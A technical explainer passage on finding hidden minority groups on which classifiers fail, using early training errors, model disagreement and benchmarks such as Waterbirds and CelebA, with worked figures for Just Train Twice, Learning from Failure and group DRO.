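# Finding the hidden groups on which a classifier fails, from training errors and embedding clusters

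## What is a hidden minority group, and why does average accuracy miss it?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels. People usually grade it by average accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. A classifier can have a high average and still fail on almost every example of some small, recognisable kind, such as birds outside their usual habitat or patients who have not yet had treatment. If nobody has labelled the examples by kind, that minority group stays hidden and its errors look random. Researchers have built methods to find such groups without these labels, mostly by studying a model's mistakes or how it represents its inputs.

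The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training images, about 95% of waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake and about 95% of landbirds in front of a forest. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, give the exact counts:

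| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Now imagine a model that ignores the bird and answers "landbird" whenever the background is land and "waterbird" whenever it is water. It gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%, but it gets all 184 landbirds on water and all 56 waterbirds on land wrong. The average doesn't show these failures. If a model went from getting every waterbird on land right to getting every one wrong, its average accuracy would drop by only 1.2 points.

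Real networks come close to this caricature. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, for a single pass over the data, it scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group. Training to convergence brought the figures to 97.3% and 60.0%. (The Waterbirds test set has as many land as water backgrounds for each kind of bird, so the background-only model would score 50% on it. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups back to their training proportions before averaging, which gives roughly the number an ordinary, equally skewed test set would give.)

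### Shortcuts, groups and the worst-group objective

The background in Waterbirds is a shortcut, or spurious correlation, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) traces such correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending their time near water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the model should use the background, and the bird would be the shortcut.

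A network may use the background instead of the bird partly because nothing in training rules it out. The network receives images and labels, but nothing that states what makes a bird a waterbird. Steinmann and colleagues add that networks tend to pick up whichever feature is easier to learn or less noisy, and that very large ones may memorise the few examples where the shortcut fails. This fits the results for a network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence. It classified every training image correctly, including those from minority groups, but got 40% of its worst group wrong on new images. So anyone who looks for a fully trained model's failures in its own training data may find none.

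A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. In a minority group, the shortcut points to the wrong label. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, whereas average accuracy weights each group by its share of the data. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) reports that an ordinary Waterbirds model has an accuracy of 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. Weighted by the training counts, the average accuracy is 97.3%, although about half of the expected errors fall on the 5% of images in the two minority groups.

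Standard training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) has the same blind spot built into its objective. It chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all $n$ training examples,

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a penalty for giving low probability to the true label. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) puts the worst group in place of the average:

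$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues does this by keeping a weight for each group. At each step it takes an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then updates the model by an amount proportional to the group's weight, so groups with high loss end up influencing the model most.

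The new objective may achieve nothing on its own, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss on any group, so the objective has little to reduce. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, standard training and group DRO both ended at 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO helps once something stops the network from memorising the training examples. With a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 21.3% under standard training and 84.6% under group DRO. When both methods were tuned for the worst group, the figures were 63.7% and 91.4%, but group DRO's average accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

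However, group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone must already know what the shortcut is and annotate thousands of examples for it. Liu and colleagues therefore treat group DRO as an upper bound on how well a method without those labels could perform.

### What a model gives away without group labels

Without group labels, we have to find hidden groups using the model and its outputs. A network turns an image into a series of lists of numbers, and a list that represents the input is called an embedding. The penultimate-layer features are the embedding just before the final decision layer (2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50). The final layer combines these features into a probability for each label, and the model's confidence is the probability of the label it predicts.

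Loss is easy to confuse with confidence, but computing it requires the true label. Suppose a model gives "landbird" a probability of 0.97 for two pictures, one of a sparrow and one of a gull in a bamboo forest. Its confidence is the same for both, but the usual logarithmic loss is 0.03 for the sparrow and 3.5 for the gull. On new, unlabelled pictures, only the confidence is available, so it can't be used to tell the correct prediction from the wrong one.

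More careful measures of uncertainty can also hide the group. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) had classifiers return a set of possible labels, calibrated to include the right one 90% of the time. In one setting, the sets included the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Calibrating each group separately raised the rate for the worst group by up to 34.5 percentage points, but that again requires knowing the groups.

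### The other benchmarks

In the version of CelebA used in this literature, the classifier predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. The training set has 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Gender is a reliable shortcut only for men, 98% of whom are not blond, compared with 76% of women.

MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the pairs often used words like "never" and "nothing" for contradictions, so 76% of the pairs with such a negation word are contradictions.

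In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the shortcut is a mention of a demographic identity. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark collection that includes CivilComments, evaluates classifiers separately on comments mentioning each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), so one comment can belong to several groups. LaBonte and colleagues merge the identities into a single yes-or-no feature, leaving four groups, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

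Liu and colleagues trained standard models on all four datasets. The counts below follow LaBonte and colleagues. For CivilComments, the counts use the four-group version, but the worst-group accuracy is for the sixteen overlapping groups (eight identities, toxic or not).

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 72.6% |
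| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments without an identity | 92.6% | 57.4% |

The smallest group is not always the one with the lowest accuracy. On MultiNLI, the model of Liu and colleagues did worst on neutral pairs with a negation word, and 12 points better on entailment pairs with one, which are rarer. On CivilComments the shortcut is weak (16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 8% of the rest), and Liu and colleagues found that simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as group DRO. This suggests to me that much of the trouble there is simply that toxic comments are rare. Waterbirds has known labelling errors, which matter more when the group of interest has only 56 members.

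Baseline worst-group accuracy also varies between experiments. With standard training on Waterbirds, it is 60.0% in one experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, 72.6% for Liu and colleagues, and 51.0% for Octadion and colleagues, who retrained only the last layer of a deliberately simple model. It depends on regularisation, stopping time and the choice of what to tune for, so an improvement is hard to interpret unless the baseline comes from the same experiment.

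The datasets are old but still used. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses three of the four. Larger models have not eliminated the problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that classify images by matching them to written descriptions. Larger models tended to do better on CelebA's worst group, but when models differed only in size, the larger one did worse in 16 of 26 comparisons.

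### Hidden stratification: the missing chest drain

In all four benchmarks, somebody knew the shortcut beforehand. The best-known case where nobody did comes from medicine. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use "hidden stratification" for data whose labelled classes contain unrecognised subsets that can affect a model's performance. They examined a detector of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Labelling the test images for drains confirmed the pattern.

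The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The detector therefore did worse on patients who still needed a diagnosis than on those whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The overall figure mostly reflected the treated patients, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

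An audit by age or sex would not have isolated this group, because the dataset had no field for drains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) criticizes current medical practice for the same limitation, since the standard check still splits the data by recorded attributes.

Hidden stratification can occur without a shortcut when one group is harder to classify. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also looked at a hip-fracture detector that caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are harder to see. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022), whose method clusters a classifier's features, distinguishes this inherent difficulty from failures caused by imbalanced data. If the groups are known, group DRO can correct for the imbalance, but no method can reduce the error below the minimum set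 by the task's inherent difficulty.

### Scoring a search, and what the search is for

Most search methods output a flagged set of suspect examples. Liu and colleagues score it against the true groups using three measures. Precision is the share of the flagged set that belongs to the group. Recall is the share of the group that the flagged set contains. Enrichment is precision divided by the group's share of the whole data, so a random sample has an enrichment of about 1.

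If we flag the 240 images that the background-only model gets wrong, recall for waterbirds on land is 100%, precision is 23% (56/240), and enrichment is 20. Precision is low only because the other 184 images belong to the other minority group. Each measure can also be high for a useless search. Flagging all 4,795 images gives perfect recall, and flagging just three waterbirds on land gives perfect precision and an enrichment of 86 but misses 53 of the 56.

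How accurate the flagged set must be depends on its use. To repair the model, it is enough to reweight the training data so that the model relies less on the shortcut, and the groups used to choose the weights can be quite wrong. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by running group DRO on CelebA with the gender attribute replaced by "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four real groups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used the correct attribute and 37.8% under standard training.

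To tell people where a model fails, a method must also identify the group correctly, because someone will act on the result, and describe it in terms they can use. A radiologist can't act on a warning about "cluster 7". Slice discovery aims to meet these requirements by searching unannotated data for describable subsets with high error. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes a similar distinction in medical imaging, between repairing a model once the groups are at least roughly known and first finding those groups when the records are incomplete.

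Once a hidden group can be described, researchers can test for it, as they have with chest drains. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) compared detectors on X-rays with and without drains. One detector had an AUC of 0.767 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.601 on those without. Its successor, trained on images with every collapsed lung outlined by hand, narrowed the gap to 0.892 against 0.831. It also had training images from more hospitals, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* instead excluded every image with a drain.

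## How do early training mistakes point to the minority group?

A fully trained network may make no mistakes on its training data, but it makes many earlier in training, and for part of that time they are mostly on the minority groups. Learning from Failure (2020) and Just Train Twice (2021) both use these mistakes as a substitute for group labels. Both depend on the network fitting the shortcut before the exceptions, which happens often but not always.

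### Why the shortcut usually comes first

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, found that a correlation does harm only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the real task. They coloured the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard image dataset, so that 99% of the training images showed a digit in the colour assigned to it. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images where digit and colour were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without this correlation. They then trained a network to name the colour instead, which made the digit the possible shortcut. The correlation was just as strong, but accuracy was 99.97%, compared with 100% without it.

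The training losses differ in the same way. When the task is to name the digit, the loss on typically coloured images quickly drops to almost zero, while the loss on the exceptions first rises and starts to fall only once the loss on typical images has nearly reached zero. When the task is to name the colour, the two losses are almost indistinguishable. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) reports a similar result for X-rays whose source was correlated with the diagnosis. A pneumonia classifier quickly learned the source, but a classifier for the source showed almost no sign of learning the diagnosis.

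The loss on the exceptions can rise because training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95 of 100 images. Those 95 images push the network towards using the background and the other five push it away, so the net push is 90% as strong as it would be if the background always matched the bird. All 100 images push the network towards using the bird's shape, but if the shape is a weaker signal, each push has less effect.

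*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) works this out for a simplified model. Let the margin be a score that is positive when the model classifies an example correctly and negative when it doesn't. Let $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ be the strengths of the real feature and the shortcut, and $\rho$ the share of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. All margins start at zero, and their initial rates of change are

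$$\text{majority: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\beta_c + (2\rho - 1)\beta_s\big], \qquad \text{minority: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\beta_c - (2\rho - 1)\beta_s\big].$$

If $(2\rho-1)\beta_s$ is larger than $\beta_c$, the minority margin turns negative, and the loss on the minority rises above its starting value of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With $\rho = 0.95$, this happens when the shortcut is more than about 11% stronger than the real feature.

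Once the network has learned the shortcut, it learns the real feature more slowly. Under the usual logarithmic loss, an example's influence on the next update is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives the true label. At the start, this is 0.5 for every example. A network that has learned exactly how well the background predicts the label gives the true label a probability of 0.95 on majority examples and 0.05 on minority examples. The average influence is then proportional to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the push towards the real feature is only 19% as strong as at the start. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derive the general factor, $4\rho(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the majority's share of the examples, assuming that one part of the network has learned the shortcut to this degree while the rest has learned almost nothing.

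LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, give a proof that covers the whole of training for one toy problem. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, and the third entry, the shortcut, usually matches the label. The minority group is the inputs where it doesn't. They prove that a small two-layer network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If the minority is small enough, the network ends up almost always right on the majority and almost always wrong on the minority, even after as much data as it would need to learn the real rule if there were no shortcut. In their simulations with a larger minority, the network eventually learned the real rule.

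The proof assumes fresh data at every step, so the network can't memorise examples. Ordinary training goes through the same examples many times, so the network can memorise the exceptions, as models in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) often did. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) describes the network as fitting the majority with one shared rule and each exception separately.

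Mistakes on the training data therefore help identify the minority group only after the network has learned the shortcut and before it has memorised the exceptions. We can try to stop training during this period, or change the loss to make the period longer.

### Learning from Failure: a model that stays biased

Nam and colleagues change the loss. They train two networks side by side, a biased one that should rely on the shortcut and a debiased one that should not. The biased network minimises the generalised cross-entropy,

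$$\text{GCE}(p) = \frac{1 - p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the true label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this turns into the ordinary logarithmic loss (cross-entropy), $-\log p$. The difference is easier to see in the gradient, which determines how an example changes the network:

$$\nabla\,\text{GCE}(p) = p^q \, \nabla(-\log p).$$

The factor $p^q$ is close to 1 for examples the network gets right and close to 0 for those it gets badly wrong. For example, a waterbird on water might have $p = 0.90$ and one on land $p = 0.04$. Under the ordinary loss, their pulls on the network's output scores are 0.10 and 0.96, so the bird on land has 9.6 times as much influence. With $q = 0.5$, the generalised loss multiplies these pulls by 0.95 and 0.20, which reduces the ratio to about 2. Since most waterbirds are on water, those on land now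 have much less chance of correcting the network.

The debiased network uses the ordinary loss, but with a weight on each example that measures its relative difficulty:

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the logarithmic losses of the biased and debiased networks. The waterbird on land has a biased loss of 3.2. If its debiased loss is 0.5, its weight is 0.87. A waterbird on water with losses of 0.05 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.14. Both networks update on every batch of examples, so the weights keep changing, and the method never commits to a list of suspects.

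When only 0.5% of the coloured training digits were exceptions to the usual pairing of digit and colour, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on the balanced test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. For hair colour on CelebA, it raised accuracy from 52.5% to 81.2% on the images where gender is a misleading cue. This was close to the 83.4% reached by group DRO, which used the group labels.

The method needs the generalised loss. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy on the digits with 1% exceptions was 49.9%, no better than the 50.3% of standard training and far below the 74.0% of the full method. The ordinary network also learns part of the real task and classifies about half of the exceptions correctly, so its losses no longer separate them from the other examples. The network trained with the generalised loss stayed near chance on the exceptions.

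Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the method still requires some human knowledge. Someone has to judge whether the shortcut in the data is easier to learn than the task. If it isn't, the biased network won't learn to rely on the shortcut, and the weights will be of little use for identifying the minority group.

### Just Train Twice: stop early and collect the mistakes

Liu and colleagues dropped the special loss and the second simultaneous network. Their method, usually abbreviated to JTT, has four steps:

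1. Train an identification model by standard training for $T$ epochs (passes over the data).
2. Run it on the training data and put every example that it misclassifies into the error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a new model on this set by standard training.

The last step minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

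With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$, this is standard training. Liu and colleagues settled on 60 epochs and a factor of 100 for Waterbirds; one epoch and a factor of 50 for CelebA; and two epochs and a factor of 6 for the two text datasets. For the image datasets, they also trained the identification model with a strong penalty on large weights, which makes memorising harder.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for all the methods that they compared. CVaR DRO, which also works without group labels, comes up again below.

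| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO, with a range from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. JTT lowers average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. In a separate comparison, *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports similar worst-group accuracy for JTT, 86.2% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA.

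These results come from settings tuned on validation data with group labels. Without group labels for tuning, JTT scored 71.2% on Waterbirds in *Change is Hard* (2023), compared with 69.1% for standard training.

### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues also checked the error set against the true groups. The table gives recall, precision and enrichment for the group on which standard training does worst.

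| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training data | Recall | Precision | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 15.9 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 10.4 |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with negation | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 2.2 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments mentioning Christians | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 8.6 |

Recall is high, but precision is so low that most of the error set must come from other groups. The published figures for Waterbirds are detailed enough to estimate how many images come from each group. A recall of 87.5% means that the set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and a precision of 19.1% means that the whole set has about 257 images. For each of the other groups, we can multiply the published enrichment by the group's share of the training data to get its share of the error set, and then by 257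 to get a count.

| Group | Training images | Enrichment | In the error set (approx.) | Share of the group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 88% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.97 | 69 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.1% |

(The counts add up to 258 because of rounding.) More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, where the background matches the bird's class. The set also misses nearly two thirds of the landbirds on water. For the two minority groups together, recall is about 49% and precision about 46%, well below the 87.5% for the single worst group.

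The identification model relied on more than the background, or its mistakes would have been exactly the 240 minority images. About 72% of its mistakes were on waterbirds, which are only 23% of the data, so it seems to have learned both to use the background and to predict landbird in unclear cases.

Liu and colleagues offer the same explanation, label imbalance, as a hypothesis. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) supports it with an experiment on four classes of handwritten digits, two common and two rare. Under standard training, the loss on the rare classes rose at first, and their accuracy improved only after about 100 steps. Exceptions to a shortcut produce the same pattern, but here the classes differed only in how common they were. An early mistake can therefore mean that the example has a misleading background, or just that its label is rare.

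Still, repeating the mixed set removes most of the link between background and bird type. JTT repeats the set's roughly 257 images 100 times, so they make up about 85% of a training set of some 30,000. In the original data, 85% of the birds on water and 1.6% of the birds on land are waterbirds. In the new set, by the counts above, the figures are about 67% and 56%. The waterbirds on water contribute to this result too, and final accuracy drops when Liu and colleagues remove them from the error set.

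CelebA looks much the same. The published figures imply an error set of around 14,000 faces, of which about three quarters are blond women and only 9% are blond men. Blond hair is the rare label, at 15% of the training images.

On CivilComments, the error set may have little to do with the shortcut. All eight groups of toxic comments, whichever identity they mention, have an enrichment of about 8.5, and all eight groups of non-toxic comments are below 0.1. The set contains about 11% of the training data, roughly the share of toxic comments in the whole dataset. It therefore looks almost identical to a list of all the toxic comments, which a first model would produce if it had hardly learned to predict "toxic".

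If that is right, balancing the labels should work about as well as JTT, and it does. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) compared methods on a stricter version of CivilComments whose groups can combine two identities. JTT had a worst-group accuracy of 60.5%, compared with 61.9% for simple reweighting by label and 63.0% for group DRO.

MultiNLI has the least informative error set of the four datasets. The error set contains about 30% of the training data, so a random selection of the same size would already include about 30% of the worst group. The errors still reflect the shortcut, since contradictions with a negation word have an enrichment of only 0.19, compared with 1.35 for contradictions without one. But JTT closes the smallest part of the gap to group DRO on this dataset.

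### Why not keep updating the list?

It may seem wasteful to take the mistakes of one early model and never look again. The final model has weaknesses of its own, and an updated list could track them. CVaR DRO (distributionally robust optimisation of the conditional value at risk) is an older approach that does this continuously. It minimises

$$\max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i = 1,\;\; 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

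The cap on $w_i$ means that the weight cannot all go to a single example. The weighted loss is largest when the weight is spread evenly over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss, so the objective equals the average loss on that fraction. Therefore, no group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data can have a higher average loss than the objective.

The guarantee may not cover the group of interest at the $\alpha$ that works best. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha = 0.2$, but waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the data, too small a group for the guarantee to cover. On CelebA, the best $\alpha$ equaled the share of blond men, so the guarantee applied, but worst-group accuracy was still 17 points below JTT's.

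They then tracked which examples had the highest loss during training. On Waterbirds, this selection swung back and forth between groups, and at some points included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, whereas the JTT error set holds nearly 90% of them throughout. On CelebA, the selected examples were slightly more likely than JTT's to be blond men, but so few examples were selected that they covered only 13% of the group. The selection probably swings because training harder on some examples lowers their loss, so others replace them, even though the model may still need the first ones to stop relying on the background.

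To test whether the updating caused the problem, Liu and colleagues added it to JTT. They trained the identification model on Waterbirds for 50 epochs as usual, but then replaced the error set at regular intervals with the final model's current mistakes. They retuned all the settings for each interval length.

| Epochs between updates | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
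| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |

Updating the error set every 10 or 20 epochs gave results 10 to 15 points below the 86.7% of ordinary JTT. Updating it every 30 or 50 epochs was no worse than never updating it, and possibly a little better. Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping the error set fixed seems to be critical, at least on Waterbirds, but their table shows only that frequent updates do harm. The set may just need to stay the same long enough for the model to learn from it.

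Learning from Failure also changes its example weights throughout training, but they depend partly on a biased network whose loss is designed to keep it from learning the exceptions. CVaR DRO has no such stable reference for its weights.

### When should the first model stop?

JTT has no special loss to prolong the period when errors point to the minority group, so its success depends on $T$. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* that the error set approaches the entire training set if $T$ is too small and the empty set if $T$ is too large. Step 3 then copies every example or none, and JTT turns back into standard training.

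Too little or too much training makes the error set less useful, even well short of those extremes. After too little training, a model may have learned only that landbirds are common, and it would then flag all 1,113 waterbirds, 95% of which are on water. Too much training removes the most useful images from the error set because the network memorises them. When Liu and colleagues varied $T$ between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds, the final model's worst-group accuracy was high from 40 to 60 epochs and lower on either side.

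No single number of epochs works for every dataset. Training ran for 60 epochs on Waterbirds and one on CelebA, but CelebA is 34 times as large, so the gap in parameter updates is much smaller, at about 4,500 and 1,300. The right stopping point also depends on the learning rate and on how strongly training penalises large weights.

Theory gives at best a lower limit on $T$. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's toy problem, the mistakes may not correspond to the minority group until the shortcut dominates the network, so $T$ must be at least that long. This first phase is short compared with the rest of training, but they leave open how to calculate its length for a real network.

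In practice, people try several values of $T$ and keep the one that gives the best final model. This takes a lot of compute, because each value produces a new error set and requires repeating step 4 on a training set that, for Waterbirds, is about six times the original size. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues report that even a single run of JTT takes on average three times as long as standard training.

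Sometimes there may be no good value. Qiu, Kuang and Goel built datasets in which the shortcut is only somewhat simpler than the real task. In one, both the label and the shortcut are "staircase" functions of strings of +1s and −1s, so called because a network learns them term by term, from simple to complex. The network learns both functions at the same time, so there is no clear period in which it has learned one and not the other. In another, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and each image has a picture of a truck or a car attached that indicates the correct answer 95% of the time.

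They paused the first model after every epoch and compared its error set with the true minority group, using the Jaccard score (the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one). On these two datasets the score was below 0.5 at every epoch. Even with the best error set they could find, retraining did not improve worst-group accuracy, which was 42% on the staircase data and 53% on the cats and dogs.

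The repair can still work when the error set has a low Jaccard score. By the counts above, the original JTT error set on Waterbirds scores only about 0.31 against the two minority groups, yet worst-group accuracy rose by 14 points. Most of the extra images in that set had the rare label, and repeating them helped. The harder datasets have balanced labels, so an error set that misses the minority group can't help in this way.

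Qiu, Kuang and Goel argue that the usual benchmarks favour these methods because the shortcuts in them are much simpler than the real task. That seems right for Waterbirds, where telling forest from lake is easier than telling a gull from a sparrow. But a chest drain takes up little of an X-ray, so a network may not learn to recognise it long before it learns to recognise a collapsed lung.

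## What other traces do minority examples leave in a model?

An error set records only whether one model classified each example correctly at one moment in training. It misses any minority example that the model happened to get right. Someone also has to choose when in training to record the errors, usually with the help of group labels. To find the minority group, other methods use more informative quantities, such as the size of a model's outputs or how easily its predictions change.

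### Disagreement between two models

LaBonte and colleagues compared four ways of picking examples for a repair method called selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). SELF trains a network as usual, picks 20 to 500 examples from held-out data, and continues training only the final layer on them. The final layer weights the penultimate layer's features, so a few well-chosen examples may be enough to make the network rely less on the shortcut.

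Two of the rules pick the examples with the highest loss, either under the fully trained model or under a copy saved early in training. (Using an early copy is JTT's idea, applied here to held-out data.) The other two pick the examples on which the fully trained model's predicted probabilities differ most from a second set, either the early copy's or the fully trained model's own under dropout, which randomly switches off part of the last layer. Measuring this difference doesn't require the true label, so people only need to label the examples that SELF picks.

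To see why two models might disagree more about minority examples, suppose that each computes a score

$$f(x) = \alpha\,\phi_{\text{core}}(x) + \beta\,\phi_{\text{sp}}(x),$$

where $\phi_{\text{core}}$ measures the bird, $\phi_{\text{sp}}$ measures the background, and a positive score means "waterbird". LaBonte and colleagues assume that both models have the same features and the same total weight $\alpha + \beta$, but divide the weight differently. The scores then differ by $|\beta_1 - \beta_2| \cdot |\phi_{\text{core}} - \phi_{\text{sp}}|$. For a waterbird on water with a bird value of 2 and a background value of 3, the second factor is 1. For the same bird on land, the background value is −3 and the factor is 5.

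The models can disagree whichever one relies more on the background. This matters on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls during training, so the early model is better on the group of interest. But if both models rely on the shortcut equally, they don't disagree in this simplified setting, however bad the shortcut is.

The table shows how much of each selection came from the worst groups. These are the two minority groups in Waterbirds, blond men in CelebA, toxic comments that mention an identity in CivilComments, and entailment and neutral pairs with a negation word in MultiNLI.

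| Selection rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all held-out data) | 50% | 1% | 7% | 2% |
| High loss, final model | 45% | 25% | 51% | 4% |
| High loss, early model | 45% | 7% | 37% | 20% |
| Disagreement, dropout | 55% | 13% | 13% | 3% |
| Disagreement, early and final model | 67% | 2% | 24% | 4% |

Waterbirds is a weak test because half of its held-out images come from the minority groups. On each of the other three datasets, one of the loss rules selects the highest share of minority examples. Yet LaBonte and colleagues got the best overall repair by selecting examples on which the early and final models disagreed, even though this method picked hardly any blond men.

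On CivilComments, half of the comments with the highest loss came from the worst group, but finetuning on them gave a worst-group accuracy of only 62.7%, compared with 80.5% for a random selection. Even after finetuning, the model classified just 0.4% of the high-loss comments correctly, apparently because the final layer couldn't fit them with the features it had. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that high loss selects the most difficult or noisiest examples, whereas disagreement selects the most uncertain ones.

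(The accuracies that they list beside these shares don't always match their main results. For dropout on CivilComments, the two figures are 79% and 69.9%, so the shares may come from different runs.)

### Clustering outputs in the first epochs

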